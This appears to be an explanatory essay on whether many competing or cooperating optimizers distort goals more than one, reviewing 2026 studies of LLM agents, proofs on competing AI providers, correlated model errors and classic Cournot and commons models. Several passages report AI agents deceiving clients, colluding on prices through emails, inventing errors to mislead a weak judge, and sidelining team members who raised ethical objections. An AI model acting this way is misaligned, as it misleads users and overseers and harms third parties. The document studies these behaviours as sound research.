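Competition may still explain why firms would train models this way and find it hard to stop. If every seller used the same trained model, each would again win half its contests, but the extra misleading pitches would remain. The two labs that both split their papers to win a bonus are in the same position. El and Zou's contests between the two trained versions of each model come close to this case. The text feedback version won an average of 50.2 to 51.6 percent of them, depending on the setting.

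### Rivals that react to each other

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns from its opponent. Two bidders compete for a contract, and each has a private profile of its true abilities. The client sees only what the bidders claim, while an auditor also sees the profiles. After a session, a bidder reviews both sides' moves and rewrites its own instructions.

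All six models that Ying and colleagues tested won more often after this revision and made false claims in a larger share of their turns. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns with deceptive content rose from 64 to 78 percent.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies can't displace, but a single revision can't establish that. The bidders had also deceived in at least 84 percent of sessions before they revised anything, so the rivalry intensified deception that was already common. In a version that steered bidders toward honesty, Google's Gemini won every contract and deceived in fewer turns. But the auditor counted more false claims per session than without the steering, so it is hard to say whether honesty or better-placed lies won those contracts.

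*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simulation in which competitors interact for much longer. Usually, four language models each run a vending machine business at a shared location for a simulated year. They set prices, buy stock and email one another, and each is scored on its own profit. Their instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception or collusion.

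Of 2,583 emails, 12.6 percent contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. About 65 percent of those contained false statements of fact, and about 21 percent involved collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to join a group that was considering a common price of $3.00 for water.

A model that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 15 percent. This is direct evidence of coupling between language models, but Li and colleagues stress that it is observational. A dispute over a delivery, for example, might have provoked both emails. Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on, so the behavior did not escalate.

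Some of this behavior may be incompetence. All 137 false claims about payments concerned transactions that the sender could have checked in its bank records, and in 73 percent of cases it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues could read a summary of the model's reasoning for 218 flagged emails, and only 33 of those summaries confirmed an intention to mislead or collude. They did not vary the number of competitors to see whether ten businesses would behave worse than four, and they compared the competing businesses with businesses run alone only on profit.

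Competition can also make models more honest if the judge is good enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a math problem and another criticizes the solution in front of a judge. A solver instructed to give wrong answers stopped doing so during training, probably because it could win more easily with correct ones. But when the judge was weak, a critic instructed to mislead kept inventing errors, and the judge believed the critic.

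### Teams compared with single agents

Other experiments compare one agent with a team whose members cooperate. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave both the same 12 tasks. Ten were consulting assignments based on US enforcement cases, such as raising a bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The other two, both programming tasks, were to recommend news articles when false stories attract more views and to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) while keeping costs down.

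Each result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For consulting, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the published principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's for an older and a newer Claude model.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
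| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more assignments, which earned them perfect ethics scores. But leaving out refusals reduced Opus 4.1's consulting gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

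The programming tasks are weaker evidence for the title's claim that AI organizations can be both more effective and less aligned. Shen and colleagues designed them so that no program could fully satisfy both aims, so a team that scores higher on one will usually score lower on the other. An earlier abstract, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, claimed the result across all settings. The later "can be" is more accurate, since the gap nearly closed for Opus 4.5 on most tasks and was mostly absent in two OpenAI models. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* also describes a Google DeepMind preprint suggesting that teams often do worse than a single agent.

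Shen and colleagues trace the ethical lapses partly to how teams divide work. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did not. Some agents then stopped emailing the colleagues who had objected. This resembles the chain from ministry to researcher, because each subtask is a proxy for the whole assignment that omits something important.

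### Why teams miss what one agent would catch

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up with five Claude models, comparing a single programmer with a team of one manager and eight programmers. In the sepsis task, 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the target was an average of $1,000 per patient. Even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients on that budget, so each team or single programmer had to choose between meeting the cost target and saving more lives.

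With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, which means they missed about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

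Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the model that labeled the behaviors was given each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the evidence consistently supported this explanation for only one of the five models.

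Having agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Teams with both measures usually made choices close to a single agent's, despite still having nine members.

The number of agents seems to matter less than how they divide the work. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 members and found that the gap did not depend strongly on team size or structure. But these agents all worked on one assignment for one client, so the result may not apply to rivals that each pursue their own metric.

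## Can optimizers with different flaws correct one another?

In most of the models so far, adding optimizers makes things worse or changes nothing. The best argument for adding them is that optimizers with different flaws may keep one another in check. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, a person who can choose among several AI systems does almost as well as if one of them shared her goals, even though none does.

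In the motivating example, a doctor asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Each model comes from a drug company that wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drugs. Suppose that, for one patient, company A's drug is worth 6 and company B's is worth 8, and that a company gains an extra 4 when the doctor prescribes its drug.

| Prescription | Doctor's utility | Company A's utility | Company B's utility | Average of the two companies |
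|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's drug | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| B's drug | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Company A prefers the worse drug, and company B exaggerates the advantage of the better one. But the average of their utilities is 2 more than the doctor's for each drug, so it ranks the drugs correctly and gives the right difference between them.

The *convex hull* of the companies' utilities is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. With two companies, it is the line segment between their utilities. The doctor's utility is the midpoint of this segment, apart from the constant 2, which affects no decision. If company B gained 8 from a sale instead of 4, the doctor's utility would still be on the segment, with a weight of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B.

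Averaging cannot remove a flaw that both companies share. If both also gained 3 whenever the doctor prescribed any drug instead of rest, every weighted average of their utilities would contain that bias, and the convex hull would no longer include the doctor's utility.

Collina and colleagues allow for an imperfect match. They write ε for the largest gap, over all actions and circumstances, between the user's utility and the best-fitting weighted average plus a constant.

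### Why a provider would offer an honest model

In the version of the game with the fewest conditions, each provider commits to a model, which is a fixed rule for responding to any conversation. The user then works out how well each model would serve her on average, picks the best one, consults it and acts. Each provider cares about what she does, even if she picks another provider's model.

By the theorem, the user's utility at every Nash equilibrium is at most 2ε below what she would get from a provider that shared her goals. For the doctor, ε is zero, so her utility is no lower than it would be with such a provider.

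To see why, suppose that half of her patients do better on A's drug and half on B's (8 against 6 in each case), and that the models on offer lead her to prescribe A's drug to everyone. On average she gets 7, company A gets 11 and company B gets 7. If company B offers an honest model, she switches to it and prescribes the better drug each time. She then gets 8 and each company gets 10. Company B gains 3 by switching to an honest model, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

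The general proof works the same way. Suppose the user is doing more than 2ε worse than she would with an honest model. Any provider could then win her over by offering one. At equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so each provider is at least as well off now as it would be if she used the honest model. Every weighted average of their utilities is therefore also at least as high now. But one of those averages is within ε of her own utility, both now and with the honest model, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off. Nobody has to know the weights, because they appear only in the proof.

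Collina and colleagues also analyze a user who talks to all the models before acting. She has the same guarantee if a provider that shared her goals could teach her which action is best. In another version, she reports her beliefs honestly and usually chooses the action that seems best. The guarantee then has further error terms and requires her information to overlap with the models' in a particular way.

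Consulting several biased advisers is not enough if they ignore one another. In an example from the paper, a judge hears from a prosecutor, who wants a conviction, and a defense attorney, who wants an acquittal. The judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' utilities add up exactly to it. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3.

If each adviser acts as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defense attorney describes all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A defendant described as innocent is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge, who acquits in a tie, lets half of the guilty go free. Her average utility is 1.67, the same as if she ignored both advisers and convicted everyone. At an equilibrium, where each adviser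 takes the other's strategy into account, the theorem guarantees her the full utility of 2.

### What the theorem asks of users and providers

The proof assumes that the user can tell which model serves her goal best. This is a strong assumption, since people use proxies because goals are hard to check. If the doctor compared models by patient satisfaction, she might not choose an honest model, and the proof would fail at that step. El and Zou's language models learned to persuade audiences with invented figures, and those audiences could not tell which model served their goals best.

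The providers have to reach an equilibrium, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge can be very hard to compute. The providers also can't change their models in response to the user, an assumption that fits today's fixed models better than agents that adapt over time. And every provider has to be able to build the honest model, because the proof depends on what would happen if each of them offered it. A company with strong incentives to expose a competitor but poor data doesn't meet this condition.

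The model also has only one user, or many users with identical goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. If providers can offer each user a different model, a similar condition on the market protects everyone. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which no model reveals anything useful. A provider may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even though this hurts all of them. Adding one user can also remove a guarantee that the others had.

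### Testing whether flaws cancel

The theorem is useful only if the convex hull of real models' utilities comes close to what people want. Collina and colleagues tested this on three datasets, fitting the weights on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest.

For 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the human, with instructions to score each action as an ordinary person with common sense would. The AI providers were the same model given 100 rewordings of that instruction. For movies, the human utility was the average rating by real viewers in the MovieLens dataset, and the providers were language models given 100 versions of a prompt to rate movies like a typical viewer.

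The error of the best weighted average fell as the number of providers grew, with diminishing returns. With all 100 providers, its mean squared error was 52 percent lower than that of the best single provider for the moral scenarios and 71 percent lower for the movies, which means the typical error was about 31 and 46 percent smaller. Prompts with really different viewpoints, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results.

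The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains answers to opinion surveys from real people and nine language models. A person's utility was 1 for the answer they gave and 0 for the others. For 50 people from each of four surveys, the best combination of models with non-negative weights consistently came closer to their answers than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the match.

These results support the idea that a combination can be closer to a person's views than any of its parts, but they are a weak test of the theorem's condition. In the moral scenarios, the simulated human shares any flaw of GPT-4.1-mini, so such a flaw can't show up as an error. The experiments report average errors, while ε is the largest error. They also measure how models answer questions, which is weak evidence of what the companies behind them want.

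The paper also computes equilibria for a simplified game with up to five or six providers and a single message from the chosen model. It uses two invented sets of utilities and a third based on MovieLens, in which the user has the average viewer's tastes and each provider has those of a genre's fans. Even at the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. Adding providers tended to raise her worst-case utility, and in most cases much of the gain came from the second provider.

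The agreement with the theorem's bound is unsurprising, since the theorem is proven. The finding that two providers may be enough is more informative, but viewers had little to lose in the movie example. A provider that simply recommended its favorite in each genre would have left the average viewer at most 0.02 worse off on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What averaging can't remove

Collina and colleagues give three reasons why a market might satisfy their condition. Providers may have opposing interests, as the drug companies do. Their goals may also be so varied that some weighted average of them comes close to the user's. Or all providers may try to match the user's goals but miss in different directions, so their errors average out.

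How well errors average out depends on how closely they are related. Suppose N errors each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of their sum includes N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ².

Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N². The variance of the average is therefore

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

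As N grows, the second term vanishes but the first does not. The table shows the variance of the average when σ² is 1.

| Number of errors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

With a correlation of 0.3, averaging 100 errors leaves a variance of 0.31σ², about 31 times as much as with independent errors. Averaging ten would do nearly as well. When ρ is positive, one can think of each error as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part. Averaging reduces only the individual parts. It also doesn't reduce a bias common to all the optimizers, which the formula leaves out because a constant has no variance.

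The drug companies' errors are at the opposite extreme, with a correlation of −1. Apart from the constant, company A's error is +2 for its own drug and −2 for the other, and company B's errors are the reverse. With N = 2, the formula gives a variance of zero, so two opposed providers can do better than a hundred independent ones.

Collina and colleagues calculate how many providers with independent, unbiased errors are enough to bring ε below a given level. Suppose there are ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world, and utilities from 0 to 1. By their formula, 415 providers are then enough for a 95 percent chance that ε is at most 0.1, in which case the user loses at most 0.2. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough in practice. But if the errors are positively correlated, even an unlimited number of providers may not be enough.

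The movie experiment suggests that shared errors matter. The simple average of the 100 AI raters did worse than the best single rater, which would be unlikely if the raters had independent, unbiased errors of similar size. The weighted average did better because the fitting procedure could favor the most useful raters, but a user can't fit the weights this way without already knowing the right answers.

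### How similar are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

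Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same link between accuracy and similar errors among 130 models. So as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but become less able to correct one another's.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Setting the formula above equal to the variance of an average of independent errors shows how many independent judges a panel is worth:

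N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For the nine judges, this is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

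Correlations differ in other panels. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models that forecast real events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Those correlations overstate the models' shared flaws, because each error is the difference between a forecast and what happened. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, so their errors would always be identical.

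*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that if all models succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they have no other connection. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them. At least two thirds of the panel's shortfall remained unexplained, so difficulty is probably only part of the reason.

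Choosing the members of a panel of judges well can help more than adding members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. But in panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed models had largely duplicated the others.

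All these tests concern mistakes, while the theorem about competition concerns what providers want. Two drug companies' models could make the same medical errors and still expose each other's bias toward their own products. The doctor would then do as well as with an honest model that made the same errors.

### When everyone adopts the better ranking

Similar errors can also do harm when nobody combines the answers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firm that hires second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

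Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is an algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that leaves both firms worse off than if neither had adopted it. Each firm still adopts it, because doing so is better for that firm whatever the other does. This holds however good the evaluators are. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down all the traffic.

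One condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the first uses a less accurate ranking. The other is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is better, on average, than the second-place candidate in the same ranking. If this holds, the firm hiring second gains from using a fresh ranking, because it may find a good candidate whom the first firm missed.

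A small example uses the Mallows model, which always meets both conditions. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the factor is 2 for human evaluators and 2.175 for the algorithm. The table gives one firm's average result.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
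|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 6.18 instead of 6.21. The first hire improves from 7.14 to 7.36, but the second falls from 5.27 to 5.00. The structure is the same as in the contest between labs that split their papers, except that each firm is using the best information it can get rather than gaming a metric.

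The loss here is only half a percent, and a slightly better algorithm eliminates it. Both firms adopt the algorithm once its factor exceeds about 2.14, and above about 2.22 they are better off than with their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4 percent and another in which each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Losses can be much larger in principle, because a bad hire can have negative value.

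The result also depends on the kind of error. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard alternative to the Mallows model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and another kind of noise, a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

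The effects may be larger for applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank real resumes and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75 percent would have got none. But 20 firms that ranked everyone correctly for the same job would also all reject the same 75 percent of applicants, so exclusion alone doesn't show that the models are making mistakes.

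## Do many weak optimizers add up to one strong one?

Testing whether the number of optimizers matters in itself requires comparing many optimizers with a single one that has everything they have between them. Comparing twenty companies with just one of them is not very informative, because twenty will usually do more of anything, good or bad, than one would alone.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, may first arise as a patchwork of narrower agents with complementary skills. The agents might work together like a company's employees, or trade in a market where prices combine what each of them knows, and so achieve things that none could achieve alone. This is plausible, since people do the same. But the paper compares the group with its members, so it doesn't follow that the patchwork would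 distort a goal more than a single system with the same total resources.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, testing a structure of several AI agents against a single agent at the same inference cost (the cost of running the models). Without that control, the team might have looked better just because it spent more. On tasks such as web shopping, the structure did not beat the single agent, and its extra roles contributed nothing.

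"Weak" also has two meanings here. A weak optimizer may have a small share of the resources, like a department with a tenth of a university's budget. Or it may compare few options, like a committee that picks the best of four candidates. A poor department can still search exhaustively for the best way to spend its money, so the two kinds of weakness need separate treatment.

### Dividing a budget

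Neth says that his model of happiness and beauty leaves out strategic interaction, among other things. To illustrate this interaction, we can add a second optimizer and a third feature, health. Utility is x + y + z, where x is happiness, y is beauty and z is health. The budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 30, and no feature can be negative. The world starts at (3, 3, 3), with a utility of 9. Splitting the budget evenly gives the highest possible utility, about 10.0.

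An optimizer that controls the whole budget and maximizes happiness alone drives beauty and health to zero. Happiness and utility then both reach about 4.8.

If an optimizer of happiness and an optimizer of beauty each get half the budget, and neither can touch the other's half, health still falls to zero because neither metric includes it. Happiness and beauty each reach about 3.86, so utility is 7.7. Dividing the budget reduces the distortion from 5.2 to 2.2, but the loss of health still leaves utility 1.3 below its starting level.

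The improvement comes from the second metric, not the second optimizer. A single optimizer maximizing x + y would reach the same state as these two, and two optimizers both maximizing x would reach the same state as one maximizing x alone. Dividing power among organizations that all use the same metric therefore changes nothing in this model.

When the starting point is poorer, the division can determine whether there is any net harm. From (2, 2, 2), where utility is 6, the single optimizer lowers utility and the pair raises it.

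The optimizers may also stop early. Suppose they first spend the budget remaining at (3, 3, 3), then take resources from the unmeasured features. The table shows utility as those features decline together.

| Level of each unmeasured feature | One optimizer, on x | Two optimizers, on x and y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 4.8 | 7.7 |

At first the two arrangements are almost equally good, and both come close to the best possible utility. By the time the unmeasured features have dropped to 2, the single optimizer has done net harm, while the pair has not. So an overseer who stops the process when results get worse has more time to notice a problem if the optimizers track different things.

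The pattern also holds under a different budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender has four features, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no feature can be negative, and the optimizers divide the budget equally among the features that at least one of them measures, final utility is 10 times the square root of the number of measured features. Utility is 10 with one measured feature, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four, so each added feature helps, but by less than the one before.

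Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the shares are fairly equal. If the optimizer of happiness controlled nine tenths of what remains after health has fallen to zero, utility would be 6.2 instead of 7.7. The second is that features cannot fall below zero. If they could fall to −10, utility would end at about −15.1 with the single optimizer and about −2.2 with the pair. The pair would still do less damage, but utility would end far below its starting value of 9.

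### Adding up small searches

Many limited searches can add up to a much larger change than you would expect from looking at any one of them. Suppose that 100 news sites each write four headlines and publish the one that will get the most clicks. Each headline's click score is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each additional point lowers readers' trust by one point.

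The best of four headlines scores about 1.03 on average. Someone inspecting a single site would see nothing odd in that score, because roughly one headline in seven scores at least that high by chance.

The total is far more unusual. The sum of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 10, since high and low scores mostly cancel. The sites together raise the sum by 103, or 10.3 standard deviations. If they chose headlines at random, a total that high would occur less than once in 10^24 attempts. Data on how trust varies in ordinary times would therefore not cover the state that the sites had produced. These are the conditions for an extremal Goodhart effect, even though each site stays well within its ordinary range.

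The comparison with one company that owns all the sites and maximizes total clicks depends on what "the same amount of search" means. The table gives results for three definitions, in standard deviations of the total. The 100 separate sites reach 10.3.

| What the company can search | Shift in the total |
|---|---|
| 400 packages, each with a random headline for every site | 3.0 |
| The same 400 headlines, in any combination | 10.3 |
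| 4^100 packages, each drawn independently | 16.4 |

A *package* here is a complete set of headlines, one for each site. If the company can only compare whole packages, comparing 400 of them helps only a little. It would need more than 10^24 packages to match the separate sites, because a package that is excellent for one site is usually mediocre for the other 99.

If the company can mix headlines freely, it gets the highest total by publishing the best headline at each site. The separate sites already do that, so in this version many weak optimizers are equivalent to one strong one.

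The last version gives the company the same selectivity as all the sites combined. Each site keeps one headline in four, so together they keep one combination in 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60. The best of that many independent packages would typically reach 16.4. The sites reach 63 percent of that, and the percentage would be about the same for 1,000 or 10,000 sites, because both figures grow with the square root of the number of sites.

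Nobody could draw 10^60 packages one at a time, but the figure of 16.4 is a rough guide to what coordination could add if combinations of headlines had their own effects, such as when several sites repeat the same rumor. An optimizer that understood such effects could find results that 100 separate editors would miss. Coordination adds nothing when the effects of separate choices simply add up.

### When side effects point in different directions

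The news sites do so much damage because more clickable headlines reduce trust at every one of them. Suppose instead that a site's most clickable headline is as likely to build trust as to destroy it. The average effect on total trust is then zero, though selection makes the total a little less predictable, raising its standard deviation from 10 to about 12.5.

The next table shows the average loss of trust for different shares of sites that gain clicks in ways that reduce trust. The remaining sites gain clicks by building trust. Losses are again in standard deviations of the unselected total.

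| Share of sites where clicks cost trust | 100 sites | 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 51 |
| 100% | 10.3 | 103 |

A split of 55 to 45 is barely noticeable with 100 sites, but with 10,000 it moves the total as far as complete agreement does among 100. The effect of a shared tendency grows in proportion to the number of sites, while random effects grow only with its square root, so even a slight tendency dominates in a large enough population. The table also covers the case in which clicks have the same weak link with lost trust at every site, with rows corresponding to correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

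This makes shared causes more important than the number of optimizers. Sites that sell to the same advertisers or use the same software to write headlines may well share a tendency without communicating. Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging for the same reason.

If the single company cared only about clicks, its headlines would also build trust in some places and destroy it in others, so cancellation would protect readers there too. But if the company had a reason to reduce trust, it could pick the harmful headline everywhere, which independent sites with mixed incentives would not do.

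A natural safeguard is to limit each optimizer's capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal argument for this for a single agent. Unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will cause a catastrophe. But however little information people provide, some proxy will let a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present situation.

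However, a limit on each agent keeps their total effect safe only if it accounts for the number of agents, as with the shared thresholds that Manheim describes. When more clicks mean less trust at every site, each of the 100 sites could shift its score by only 0.1 on average if the total is to stay within one standard deviation of normal. Choosing the better of two headlines shifts it by 0.56, so a site would have to publish a random headline more than four times out of five. With 10,000 sites, the limit would be ten times stricter.

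### Sharing a resource

None of these optimizers responds to the others. An example from *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) shows what changes when they do. A vacant lot next to a village is convenient for parking, but gets less convenient as more cars use it. There is plenty of parking a mile away.

Suppose the lot is no better than the distant parking once N cars use it, and let Q be the number of cars divided by N. Each space is then worth 1 − Q, and the whole lot is worth Q(1 − Q). This total is highest when Q is 1/2, so a sole owner who charges for parking would admit N/2 cars.

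Now suppose that N operators each decide how many cars to bring. An operator with q cars earns q(1 − Q). A small addition to its cars earns 1 − Q per car, but the extra crowding costs it q per car on those it already has. It therefore stops when q = 1 − Q. The same is true of every operator, so Q = N(1 − Q), which gives

Q = N / (N + 1).

Two operators fill two thirds of the lot, and ten fill ten elevenths. With N operators, the lot's total value is N/(N + 1)², which falls from 0.25 with a sole owner to 0.22 with two operators and 0.08 with ten, and approaches zero as N grows.

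Here many weak optimizers do more damage than one strong one. The sole owner is at least as strong as the N operators together and could fill the lot, but it holds back because it bears the entire cost of crowding. An operator with N − 1 equal competitors bears only 1/N of that cost. An operator's own earnings are a proxy for the value of the lot, and this proxy is perfect for a sole owner but gets worse as the number of owners grows.

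Weakness would therefore protect the lot if it limited the total number of cars. If each operator had a permit for 1/(2N) of the cars, all of them would use their permits in full, and the lot would be as full as under a sole owner, for any N. But if each can bring up to 1/N, the limit has no effect, because each operator brings only 1/(N + 1) at equilibrium.

People sometimes find other solutions. In *Duality in Property*, Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter mention lobster fishermen in Maine who enforce their own rules about who may fish where. The equilibrium describes what happens when nobody can make or enforce such an agreement.

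### Rivals who sell the same thing

The same equations can describe a good outcome. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Augustin Cournot imagined two people who own identical springs and sell the water in the same market. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 1 − Q when total sales are Q. A seller of q units earns q(1 − Q), as an operator of the parking lot does. With N sellers, total sales are therefore N/(N + 1), and the price is 1/(N + 1).

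Cournot argued that the two owners could restrict their sales to the level that would earn them the most together only through a formal agreement. Without one, either could gain temporarily by departing from that level, but the other would then react, and their successive reactions would take them further from it. He also showed, without assuming a linear relation between price and sales, that the price keeps falling as the number of sellers grows.

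The sellers' joint profit falls in exactly the same way as the value of the parking lot, but buyers receive what the sellers lose, and some people can now buy who couldn't afford to before. Buchanan and Yoon emphasize that competition among users of a shared resource destroys value, while competition among sellers transfers it to customers. Many optimizers therefore distort the goal more than one does if the goal is the sellers' joint profit, but less if it is the combined gain of buyers and sellers.

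The simple version omits that the same output costs more to produce when many firms compete. Cournot pointed out that a monopolist would close its most expensive plants, while a competitor with an expensive plant keeps it open as long as it earns anything. He still found that competition lowers the price. Buyers gain only because the sellers, unlike the creators in the clickbait game, compete to provide what people want.

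### Sellers who need one another

Cournot's other case reverses the result. He supposed that copper and zinc were used only to make brass, and that each metal had a single seller. If the copper seller raises its price, brass gets more expensive and people buy less of it, so the zinc seller loses sales too. Each seller ignores the loss its price causes the other because it doesn't bear that loss, so both charge more than a single owner of the two metals would.

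With N ingredients, each with its own seller, and the same demand as before, the price of the finished product is N/(N + 1) and people buy only 1/(N + 1), so the price and quantity are swapped compared with the earlier sales game. The table gives the total value achieved in each of the three games as a percentage of the best possible. In the two sales games, total value includes the gains of both buyers and sellers.

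| Number of optimizers | Shared parking lot | Rival sellers | Complementary sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 89% | 89% | 56% |
| 3 | 75% | 94% | 44% |
| 10 | 33% | 99% | 17% |

If two sellers of complementary goods merge, the price falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and their joint profit rises from 0.22 to 0.25, so the sellers and their customers both gain. Competition authorities take this into account. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, quotes European Commission merger guidelines that call it the "Cournot effect".

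Buchanan and Yoon get the same result by giving several people the right to keep cars out of the lot. One person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and drivers need both. As the number of colors grows, the lot gets emptier. One of their examples is Moscow in the 1990s, where kiosks filled the streets while many buildings stood empty because any tenant needed the consent of several parties. Another is a proposed resort in Sardinia that needed approval from several agencies, including a tourist board and a wildlife agency.

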